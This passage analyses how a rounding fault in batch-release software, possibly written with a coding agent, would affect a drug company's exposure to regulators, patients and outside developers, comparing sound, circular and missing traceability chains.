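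Causation is much harder to prove. A tablet labelled as 100 micrograms contains 105.05 micrograms if it matches the batch result. The company could lawfully have sold one with 105.04, and no doctor could tell the two apart. The patient can reply that working software would have rejected the batch, so the tablets would have come from another one. If that batch had measured exactly 100 percent, the difference would be 5.05 micrograms a day. But the patient would still have to persuade the court that this difference caused the disturbance, and the company would point out that the limits allow almost as large an excess. The patient would probably lose. The claim would be far stronger if the same software had released tablets at 130 percent.

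The quality of the chain matters more for the company's other disputes. A sound chain would have stopped the agent's fault, but it can miss a less obvious one with the same effect. For example, the instrument's interface might send 105.05 as a binary fraction slightly below that value, which then rounds down to 105.0. T-1 would not reveal this if the tester had entered exact decimals directly into the calculation.

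| | Sound chain, unexpected fault | Complete but circular chain | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the file shows | A correct expected result and a test that missed the interface | A wrong expected result, approved by a named reviewer | Nothing about rounding |
| Regulator | One bad batch from a system that was otherwise under control | One bad batch and a review that failed | One bad batch and a system that nobody validated |
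| Patient's no-fault claim | Depends on the tablets | Depends on the tablets | Depends on the tablets, perhaps with help from a presumption |
| Claim against an outside developer | The company can show what it ordered and tested | The developer can say that the company approved the test | The company may struggle to show what it ordered |

Even with the sound chain, the company released a batch it should have rejected, and the FDA could still call the batch adulterated. But the company can show which version introduced the fault, search for other results of 105.05, and find every calculation that uses the same interface. The recall may involve only one batch. The company's executives also have good evidence that they maintained a working system, which would make a prosecution even less likely.

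With the circular chain, an inspector or the patient's expert will soon compare T-1 with UR-1 and see that they conflict. The reviewer's signature then proves that the company approved a test contradicting its own requirement. This is evidence of carelessness, but not of deliberate wrongdoing unless somebody had noticed the contradiction. The company can still use its version records to limit the recall.

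Without a traceability chain, the company cannot show when the fault appeared or what else it affected, so it may have to recheck every batch made since it installed the software. The FDA could treat all of those batches as adulterated, including the good ones. In Europe, the patient might argue that the court should presume a defect because the missing validation breaches a mandatory safety requirement. The company would reply that Annex 11 is guidance and that validation rules govern the software, not the tablet. Courts have not yet settled this, and the patient may not need the argument, because the batch record already shows the excess.

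If an outside developer wrote the code, a sound trace chain could help the company recover the cost of the recall. If the company's own developer used a coding agent, the AI vendor is the only outside party the company can pursue, and the vendor's terms probably made the company responsible for checking the code.
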